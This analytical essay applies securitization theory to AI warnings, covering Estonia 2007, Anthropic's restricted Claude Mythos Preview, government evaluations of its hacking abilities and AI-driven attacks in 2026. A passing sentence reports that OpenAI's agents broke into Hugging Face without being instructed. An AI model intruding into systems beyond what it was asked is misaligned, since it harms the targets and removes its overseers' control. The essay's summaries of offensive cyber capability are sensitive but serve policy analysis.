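The public now seems to see AI experts more like climate scientists than like the computer scientists of 2009, though this is an impression that a survey could test. As in environmental debates, people have repeatedly watched the participants dispute the evidence. Researchers accuse each other of complacency or alarmism, legislators ask who pays them, and public figures such as Prince Harry sign their statements. This is consistent with Hansen and Nissenbaum, who allowed for such changes.

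Oil companies gain from doubt about climate science, whereas AI companies build the technology that some of their own leaders and employees warn about. A warning can make a company's product seem impressively powerful, but it can also bring regulation and lawsuits, so it is hard to tell from a company's interests whether it is exaggerating the danger.

AI experts are still closer to the computer scientists than to climate scientists in their control of the evidence. Anyone can download temperature records, and many universities run their own climate models. But a few companies hold the best data on whether AI is accelerating AI research, and they decide who sees it. If Byrne's committee gets its confidential copy, it can hire its own advisers and disagree with METR, but if Anthropic refuses again, the committee will have to keep relying on METR's judgment.

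## How do the three work together, in Estonia in 2007 and with Claude Mythos in 2026?

For Hansen and Nissenbaum, cyber security stands out mainly because of how disaster scenarios, appeals to everyday experience and deference to experts support one another. Familiar harms such as card fraud make cascading failures believable. The threat of cascading failures makes personal carelessness a public danger, since a neglected update matters to the whole country only if hijacked computers could help bring down its networks. Experts vouch for both the threat and the danger of carelessness, and hardly anyone else can check their claims.

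A warning that combines all three can persuade people even if the evidence for each part is thin. Someone who has been robbed online and then hears an engineer describe the collapse of the banking system may not notice that the theft is little evidence for such a collapse. Cases where one part was weak help show how much the combination matters. In Estonia, the experts could not deliver what the government needed, and when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, most people had no experience of the danger.

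### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government decided to move a memorial to Soviet soldiers of the Second World War from a park in central Tallinn to a military graveyard. Many ethnic Russians in Estonia saw the move as a threat to their culture and status, while ethnic Estonians tended to see the memorial as a relic of occupation. During protests over the move, police arrested 1,300 people, about 100 people were injured and one person died.

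Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic, bringing down those of the president, parliament, several government agencies, news media and the two largest banks. Someone posted a fake apology from the prime minister and gave his photograph a Hitler mustache. The defense minister called it "a national security situation", and The New York Times called it "the first real war in cyberspace".

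Everyday experience made the warning persuasive. Estonians could not bank online, read the news or reach public authorities on the affected sites, and foreign readers could picture the same thing happening to them. The attackers had hijacked many of the computers they used without the owners' knowledge, so carelessness at home was connected to another country's security. Press reports were full of technical claims, including one that the attackers had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers.

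However, the attacks caused no cascade, and the Daily Mail remarked that "in Estonia no one died". The attackers did not break into the systems that run electricity, finance or traffic, either because they could not or did not want to.

The experts also failed to identify the culprit. Estonian officials said they had traced the first round of attacks to internet addresses in President Putin's administration. Russian officials denied involvement and said hackers could have used those addresses to cause trouble between the two countries. The second round came through hijacked computers in many countries, which made tracing even harder. NATO and the European Union carefully distanced themselves from the accusation against Russia.

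This mattered because Estonia wanted its allies to treat the attacks as an attack on its sovereignty, which could have triggered NATO's mutual defense clause. The allies refused, but they sent cyber security teams, and over the next year NATO adopted a policy on cyber defense and supported a research center in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this a partial success for the Estonian government. That is fair given the press coverage and new institutions, but the government failed to get what it most wanted from its allies.

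Their most convincing point is about the quarrel with the Russian minority over the memorial, which had led to the attacks. Estonian officials called the hacking terrorism and left it to computer experts to trace the attackers and design defenses. As a result, the government stopped mentioning the quarrel to the international press. This is a good example of the "double move" out of politics, whether or not the Russian state was responsible.

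Estonia was not a very demanding test of the framework, though. Hansen and Nissenbaum don't specify how strongly each of the three has to be present, so a case without a cascade or an identified attacker could still count in its favor. Few well-known cyberattacks would have failed such a test.

### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

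*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash machines remotely. The search cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. The model was also good at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

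Anthropic described the dangers more vaguely. It wrote that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It noted that banks, medical records, logistics and power grids depend on software with flaws. It said defending that software might take years, while AI would probably advance a great deal within months, so "we need to act now".

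This is securitizing language, with several referent objects and a deadline, but it is only slightly hypersecuritizing. Anthropic did not describe one failure leading to the next, and a deadline of months leaves a legislature time to meet. The announcement is a cyber security warning from an AI company rather than an AI catastrophe claim, because it did not mention mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

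Everyday experience played a small part too. Anthropic mentioned attacks on hospitals and schools, but its main evidence was flaws that nobody had noticed for decades. Having had card details stolen doesn't help someone judge a bug in OpenBSD. The warning relied on technical demonstrations instead, which makes technification the most useful of the three concepts here.

Like the White House in 2003, Anthropic described a grave threat and presented technology as the solution. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools had, although they wrote that the transition "may be tumultuous".

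### Who got access?

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack.

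The independent software developer Simon Willison supported the decision on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He thought the software industry needed the time. Willison has also criticized AI companies for leaving security decisions to users, so he does not simply take their side.

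Securitization theory does not fit this step well. A securitizing actor normally asks an audience to accept an exceptional measure, but Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to withhold its own product. The experts Hansen and Nissenbaum describe warned about weapons other people had, whereas Anthropic had built what it was warning about and could decide who received it.

That decision had political consequences. All 11 partners were based in the United States, but people all over the world use the software. A bank with early access could look for flaws in its systems before its rivals could check theirs. Anthropic presented the program as a way to secure "the world's most critical software", a goal that hardly anyone would oppose, and this drew attention away from the choice of partners. The company did suggest that an independent body, with members from business and government, might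 eventually take over such work. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a program that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, but the company still ran it.

### What outsiders could check

In April outsiders could verify very little, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of some of its hidden reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the text has not changed. This prevents the company from inventing a discovery afterwards, but readers in April could not use the hashes to judge how serious the flaws were. Anthropic also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them.

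*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that governments wanted independent verification. The British government's AI Security Institute had early access to the model and had been running tests of this kind since 2023. The firm notes that the institute's job was to measure what the model could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so.

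But the simulated company had no staff defending it and lacked common defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It recommended security updates, access controls and good record-keeping. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which represented industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

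The institute confirmed that the danger was real but described it more narrowly than Anthropic had. Hansen and Nissenbaum mostly describe experts who use their authority to support an alarm, so their account is less useful for understanding experts who confirm part of a warning and recommend ordinary precautions.

### Banks, patches and share prices

Financial authorities reacted quickly. On 15 April Reuters reported that the European Central Bank planned to question banks about the risks. On 19 May the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and to map the cyber risks of AI models. In July the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *A Mythos moment?*, in which four of its staff asked whether the model required a fundamental rethink of how robust the financial system is (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues,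 2026).

Their paper comes closer to describing a cascade than Anthropic's announcement does. Banks and payment systems are tightly connected and often use the same software and suppliers, so an attack on one could affect many others. The paper estimates that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 using Mythos Preview, and could cost $50 to $100 using the cheapest models. Defenders have to protect every system all the time because an attacker needs only one way in. A bank supervisor can investigate these costs and connections, unlike the bare list of disasters in RAND's 1996 exercise.

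Aldasoro and colleagues also explain the link between private carelessness and public danger in economic terms. A firm that finds and reports a flaw pays for work that also benefits every other firm using the same software, so firms are likely to do too little of it. The paper concludes that authorities should coordinate the search for flaws and the exchange of information, but it does not call for emergency powers.

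The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued their own warning on 22 June. They urged leaders to expose fewer systems to attack and install security fixes faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes their alert: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

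All of this was aimed at software companies, executives and technical staff. In 2003 the White House told every American to secure her own part of cyberspace, but in 2026 a home user could do little about a flaw in her browser except let the browser update. Central banks and ministers took the warning seriously even though it required almost nothing of ordinary people and drew little on their experience. A cyber warning can therefore succeed, at least with specialists and officials, without the full interplay that Hansen and Nissenbaum describe.

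Some software makers did fix more flaws. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement. The number of critical flaws published across all software rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that this number also depends on the size of the software industry and how many researchers are looking for flaws.

Investors were another audience for Anthropic's announcement. Shares in several cyber security companies fell sharply compared with the market when it came out. The common explanation was that investors feared AI would make existing security products obsolete. If they had mainly expected a wave of attacks, they should have expected these companies to sell more. They seem to have believed Anthropic's claims about the model and treated them as news of a powerful competitor.

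### Did the alarm serve the company?

Skeptics said Anthropic was exaggerating, and the company did have an interest in making its model sound powerful. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also said in its announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", a policy that suits an American AI company.

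In *Mythos or mirage* (2026), Rhidian Jowers advised security staff to "look past the marketing" to the problems that such a model would create for them. His employer, Airbus Protect, published the piece and sells security services, so it is not disinterested either. Mohammad Ahmad, an academic at West Virginia University, took a middle position, summarized in the title of the university's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026).

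In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Most of the roughly 15 benchmarks it combined measure exploitation, and on these Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview.

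Epoch found weaker evidence of a large improvement in finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported many more flaws than before, but they had also received large amounts of free computing for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that making them widely available would probably force firms to fix flaws much faster.

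Epoch's findings support Anthropic's decision to restrict access better than they support the company's most quotable claim, about "thousands" of flaws. Anthropic restricted the model partly because it was so good at building attacks, and Epoch found a clear advance there. The number of flaws was a less reliable sign of progress. Anthropic's commercial interest was a good reason to check its claims, but it was no basis for deciding which were true.

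### The attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026 someone released ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to test a network's defenses by attacking it. Criminals were using it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Hacker News. The software platform GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but it kept spreading. A search of data from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

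On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. He said this was because attackers could now find and exploit old flaws on a much larger scale, not because AI had invented new kinds of attack. By then experts had seen a surge in newly found flaws but no matching rise in attacks.

Three weeks later the center reported a rise after all. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that it had been under way since September, and that attackers were combining tools such as ARTEX with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. The center did not think AI had made established security practices obsolete,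 but said it left less room for error at organizations that neglect the basics.

Anthropic had correctly predicted that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent. But the attackers that autumn mostly used cheap models against known weaknesses, whereas Anthropic had emphasized a model that could find unknown ones. The attacks are therefore little evidence of whether that danger was as great as the company thought. Software makers had used the intervening months to fix flaws, which may have prevented worse attacks. Nobody can know what would have happened if Anthropic had made Mythos Preview generally available in April.

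The more specific danger may be getting closer. On 1 December Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to a new result from the AI Security Institute. Two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, although nobody had deliberately planted a flaw for them to find. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

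The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that "SI-enabled campaigns" had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order by President Trump requires agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The term makes the attackers' tools sound far more powerful than they are. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, unlike in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The FBI named no victims or culprits and did not say how many attacks there had been, so readers could not judge their scale from the warning.

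The FBI's advice shows how the speed of AI attacks can change who makes decisions. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau wants organizations to contain such attacks automatically but have a person approve payments. If software cuts off a hospital's computers before anyone has looked at the problem, somebody must have decided in advance which systems it may cut off. In hypersecuritization, speed is a reason to settle the important questions before a disaster. Here the same reasoning applies to one organization's network, whose managers can debate the rules beforehand and change them later.

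Ordinary people were also beginning to notice computer trouble. A few weeks before the FBI's warning, outages had disrupted Microsoft platforms and systems at several federal agencies. Someone who could not get into her email that day might have found a national cyber disaster easier to believe in. Officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cyber security incident. In this case, experts weakened the link between everyday trouble and catastrophe by telling people that most of the outages were not attacks.

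## If the danger is real, what is left of the criticism?

Calling a warning hypersecuritized doesn't show that it is false, though critics who use the term often conclude that it is. The more important criticisms would still apply if the danger were real.

Suppose a researcher warns that AI agents could shut down power grids, payment systems and hospitals on three continents within an hour. An analyst finds all the features of hypersecuritization in the warning: many severe harms, a near-instant cascade and no precedent. She has read the text closely, but she hasn't inspected a power grid or tested an AI model. Of the features she found, only the lack of precedent is a fact about the world, and it does little to settle whether the warning is true.

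To conclude that the warning is false, she needs another premise, such as that warnings of this kind usually exaggerate. Buzan's definition contained that idea, but Hansen and Nissenbaum removed it. They also state in a footnote that they treat security as a practice "rather than a material condition or a verifiable fact". She therefore can't use their definition to show that the warning is false.

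If she looks for the premise in the record of past warnings, she will find no hypersecuritized warning that came true, because the definition covers only scenarios that have not taken place. A fair record would include warnings that sounded much the same beforehand but later came true. In July 2004, for example, American emergency officials rehearsed their response to a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The exercise had predicted about 60,000 deaths, but fewer than 2,000 people died.

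The record would also have to deal with warnings that people acted on. Governments and companies spent years repairing old software before 1 January 2000, and little went wrong that day. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had always been small.

Scholars make the same mistake. Lacy and Prince attribute to Hansen and Nissenbaum a definition in which hypersecuritization involves a danger of exaggerated threats and excessive countermeasures, although Hansen and Nissenbaum had removed exaggeration from the definition. In the symposium that Rita Floyd opens in *Symposium introduction*, the criminologist Ian Loader compares studies of securitization with studies of "moral panics" about crime. He argues that both usually assume the alarm is out of proportion without giving grounds for it, which he calls "critique by insinuation".

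### Criticisms that survive

Even a real danger doesn't determine the response. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The AI Futures Project wants a pause. Both expect AI to become enormously powerful, but their proposals are nearly opposite.

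A measure can also outlast the reason for it. Physicists had good grounds to warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that the German program was far behind, but the American one continued and produced the bombs used on Japan. Someone could criticize the decision to continue without thinking the original warning was foolish.

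The question of who decides matters more if the danger is real. If METR is right about how fast Anthropic's research is moving, for example, British legislators have more reason to see the redacted evidence.

A warning can also shut other concerns out of debate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* observes that most discussion of AI catastrophe assumes a sudden, decisive event. A government that accepts this picture might watch a few laboratories closely and pay little attention to how its own ministries are coming to depend on AI. That neglect could be a mistake even if the sudden catastrophe is a real danger.

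These criticisms still depend partly on the facts, though. If a takeover were three weeks away, a year of public hearings would be a poor response, so anyone who objects to haste needs some view of how much time there is.

### Too much alarm, or too little?

Lacy and Prince divide opinion on cyber security into three camps. "Cyber catastrophists" think digital disaster is possible and that people often underrate it. Some fear attackers, while others, such as the French theorist Paul Virilio, fear accidents in systems so closely connected that a local failure becomes a global one. "Digital realists" consider cyberattacks a nuisance with mostly economic costs, and worry that governments will waste money on the wrong dangers. "Techno-optimists" expect better technology and institutions to fix most problems, and are more afraid of governments that use security to justify watching their citizens.

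Catastrophists and realists disagree about how bad an attack could be, while optimists mainly fear what states will do in response. These are separate questions, so a person could consistently believe both that AI might kill millions and that the surveillance proposed to stop it would be intolerable.

Lacy and Prince want scholars to stay open to all three views, partly because the professionals they talked to were. One felt like a catastrophist when working for one organization and an optimist when working for another. Staying open is sensible advice for researchers, but it gives a minister little help in deciding how to allocate a budget.

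Their worry about "organized irresponsibility" is more useful. Critics of technification usually fear that experts will lend their authority to an alarm. Lacy and Prince add that experts may overlook a danger because their organization wants speed, efficiency or lower costs, without anyone outside being able to notice. They concede that this fear may be groundless. But the Hugging Face break-in followed mistakes by OpenAI's own staff, so a critic who had spent the previous year telling OpenAI to be less alarmed would have been worrying about the wrong problem.

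### When is an emergency justified?

Hansen and Nissenbaum's approach gives an analyst no way to say that one emergency was warranted and another was not. Floyd thinks scholars can study how people construct threats and still accept that some threats are real. Her theory of just securitization adapts principles from the ethics of war to measures that most reasonable people would reject in normal times because of the harm they risk. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she calls alarming speech that an audience accepts "merely" rhetorical, and reserves full securitization for cases where somebody's behavior changes too.

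Starting such measures is permissible only if five conditions hold:

- An objective threat endangers the survival or essential character of something, with a sufficiently high probability.
- That thing deserves protection. Human beings always do, while a state or an ecosystem has to serve basic human needs.
- Those who declare the emergency sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
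- The measures are more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics.

Further rules require the measures to be appropriate, to do as little harm as possible and to respect certain human rights. The emergency must end once the threat has gone, or immediately if it was unjust. *Just Initiation of Securitization* (Floyd 2019) treats just cause as the most important principle. An emergency that meets the conditions is permissible, but according to *When is securitization morally required*, it becomes a duty only when it is also the last resort.

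A law might let officials inspect any large AI data center and shut it down without going to court. Humanity clearly deserves protection, but if an AI company lobbied for the law, its sincerity would be open to question, because the cost of complying might keep out smaller competitors. Judging the law would also mean weighing a lower chance of catastrophe against delayed medicines and a powerful new inspectorate. And the law would have to work better than alternatives such as compulsory testing, which it might not if developers moved abroad.

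The first condition is the hardest to apply because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and "sufficiently high" doesn't specify a number. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that the theory does not account for how complicated it is to evaluate threats. Floyd can reply that people judge self-defense by the evidence available at the time, so a government doesn't need certainty. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what the government should do when experts interpret the same evidence differently. The theory is useful in practice because it requires critics to say which condition a measure fails. A critic who says "this is hype" then has to make a claim about probability, motive or harm that other people can check.

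Loader doubts that officials in an emergency would stop to consult a list of principles, and points out that they often deny declaring an emergency at all. On timing, Floyd replies that two weeks passed in Britain between Boris Johnson's first instruction to stay at home with coronavirus symptoms and a legally binding lockdown. Legislators probably have more time with AI. Even if a takeover would take only minutes, they can debate data centers and testing for months beforehand.

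The legal scholar Fiona de Londras raises a harder problem. International counterterrorism has grown through resolutions, standards and institutions that rarely look like emergency powers and that nobody seems able to undo. A theory about exceptional measures doesn't cover them, and Floyd concedes this.

### Threats and risks in American texts on AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless recommend ordinary rules for AI. Their case draws on their study of 25 American texts. The press articles among these came from CNN and The New York Times. They began with codes from securitization theory, added others after a first reading, and ended up with 30. They then used software to count how often each code occurred and identify which codes occurred together.

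They distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat-based language describes a direct danger to survival, usually from an adversary, and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based language describes conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. Both differ from normal politics, in which people trade one good against another.

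"Security" was the most frequent of the codes listed, with 1,367 occurrences. "Regulation" occurred together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. So talk of risk and talk of adversaries do tend to come with different remedies.

Two official documents show the contrast most clearly. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. The commission's report referred to China 696 times. The researchers suggest that a body's official role shapes its language, and the party in power may too. These explanations are hard to separate because most of the threat-based documents date from President Trump's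 first term, though a 2020 Trump order mostly used the language of risk.

Most of the expert texts were written on behalf of humanity. The main exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he speaks for the "free world" against rivals such as China. Three of the texts came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. They warned of catastrophe but asked for research and international governance, so the researchers classed them as risk-based. The researchers classed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as threat-based, which is debatable because the statement uses the word "risk" and demands little.

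The finding about humanity depends heavily on which texts were selected. Scientists from several countries, including China, took part in the dialogues, so they were unlikely to issue a joint statement about American supremacy. The article also doesn't report checking whether a second person would have coded the texts the same way. Still, the differences between the two official documents are too large for a few disputed codings to remove.

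Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also funded the study, so they do not argue that the danger is imaginary. They want governments to manage it through conventional policy because threat-based language concentrates power, diverts money from other needs and makes international agreement harder. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such duties are normal for drug companies and aircraft manufacturers.

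They think, however, that registering and controlling every AI system above a certain level of capability would probably require securitization first. Yet in aviation, their own comparison, regulators register, inspect and can ground every airliner without anyone having to declare an emergency. Ordinary politics may therefore allow stricter control of AI than they assume.

Ordinary measures are also easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. For those who opposed the order, this was democracy working properly, but such easy reversal is a serious weakness if the danger is real and growing. Risk management doesn't always remain modest, either. The researchers acknowledge that it can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves, and de Londras's example shows how routine rules can accumulate without an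 end date. A legal time limit on each measure would help with this accumulation, though not with the speed of AI research. The researchers' case is strongest for measures that would be worth having even if the catastrophe never came, such as reporting and independent testing. It is weaker if AI will replace human researchers in 2027, because new regulations often take years to write.

### Can talk of a race start one?

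*Situational Awareness* treats a government takeover of advanced AI as inevitable. Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, objects that the essay helps bring about the dangerous world it claims to describe. If American officials believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate, they will hurry. Chinese officials will see this and hurry too, which the Americans will take as proof that they were right. Each side may then consider attacking the other's data centers before it is too late.

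Futerman relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied past attempts to treat dangers like nuclear weapons as threats to all of humanity. Sears found that these attempts mostly failed when great powers put their own security first. Futerman accepts that AI could destroy humanity but objects to making the United States the referent object. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also draw on Sears and thank Futerman for his comments, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

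Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, makes a related argument about institutions. By securitization he means something narrower than the Copenhagen School does, the transfer of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands to national security agencies. He wrote in early 2025, a week after Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that great powers deter each other from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage. (Hendrycks also runs the Center for AI Safety.)

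In Leicht's account, several groups gain from predicting such a transfer. Leading AI companies could become defense contractors that start-ups can't displace. Firms that already sell AI to the military could impress their investors. Safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who dislike regulating business. Other organizations then adopt the language of national security to stay relevant, until hardly anybody asks whether the transfer is a good idea. Leicht thinks the transfer would be almost impossible to undo and would weaken outside experts and democratic oversight, because the government could always say that critics had not seen the secret evidence.

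One reply is that governments respond more to what AI can do than to essays about it. Leicht's evidence that Washington was holding back is now out of date. He noted, for instance, that Trump had presented a $500 billion investment in computing for OpenAI almost entirely in civilian terms. Since then, the National Security Agency has reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research after AI models found weaknesses in encryption. The agency did not need predictions about AI to prompt that request. But the public learned of the request from a newspaper, which is the loss of oversight that Leicht predicted.

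The commission made its Manhattan Project proposal about five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, which fits the self-fulfilling account somewhat better. But the timing proves little, because the commission was set up to examine the security implications of trade with China and had reason to worry about China without the essay.

Another reply, from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, is that national fear sometimes protects everyone. If the United States forces AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. The United States gave up its biological weapons program largely for its own security, and an international ban followed. On this view, the effect depends on whether officials fear the technology more than the rival. Fear of the technology can lead two hostile governments to take compatible precautions, but a government that mainly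 fears losing to its rival has a reason to cut precautions.

This seems right, and it narrows Futerman's objection. Talk of national security is most likely to produce a race when it presents AI as a prize. A warning that AI could escape everyone's control gives both governments a reason to slow down, though each would still need a way to verify that the other had.

### Is cyber security a sector at all?

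The remaining objections concern the framework itself. *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity* (Olteanu, 2024) argues that cyber security is not a separate sector because it has no referent objects or securitizing actors of its own. Online banking belongs to economic security, and the computers that control a power station belong to military and political security. Olteanu grants that governments have securitized cyberattacks, but they have also securitized terrorism, which is not considered a sector. He says Estonian officials stressed Russia, a threat they already knew, rather than computers.

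Hansen and Nissenbaum can answer that they define a sector by how people connect referent objects, so a sector can borrow those objects from elsewhere and still count as a sector. Olteanu himself quotes an interview in which Buzan said there is "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors". The dispute is about which classification is more useful, so finding more cyberattacks can't settle it.

Whether the three concepts apply to AI depends partly on whether cyber security is a sector with its own grammar. If it is, the concepts describe parts of a whole, and an analyst who finds one in another field might expect the others. She would also have to explain whether AI belongs to the cyber sector or has a grammar of its own. If Olteanu is right, the concepts are separate tools that anyone can apply to a new subject, but finding one is no reason to expect the rest. AI would probably fail his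 test for a sector too, because humanity is already the referent object in warnings about nuclear war and climate change, and the scientists, companies and governments that warn about AI also speak about other dangers. It is safer to look for each concept separately, since that works whichever side is right.

Another weakness is that the evidence is mostly Western. Hansen and Nissenbaum admit this, and say their framework may need adjusting for governments that restrict the internet to protect themselves, such as those of China and Belarus. They expect disaster scenarios, everyday experience and expert authority to appear there too, but in different forms. Lacy and Prince add that Western writing often treats the rest of the world as a source of villains, and call for research on topics such as mobile payments in Ghana and Nigeria.

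The gap is especially a problem for AI, because the argument about self-fulfilling talk depends on how Chinese officials interpret American statements, and we can't learn that from a study of 25 American texts. Someone would need to read whatever Chinese officials, scientists and companies say to one another in public.

The framework also focuses more on speech than on practice. Hansen pointed out in 2000 that people in danger may be unable to say so because speaking would endanger them further. AI has a milder version of this problem. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. An analyst who studied only public statements at the time would have missed some of the best-informed worries. She would also miss a company quietly withholding a dangerous model or an agency quietly taking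 control of one.
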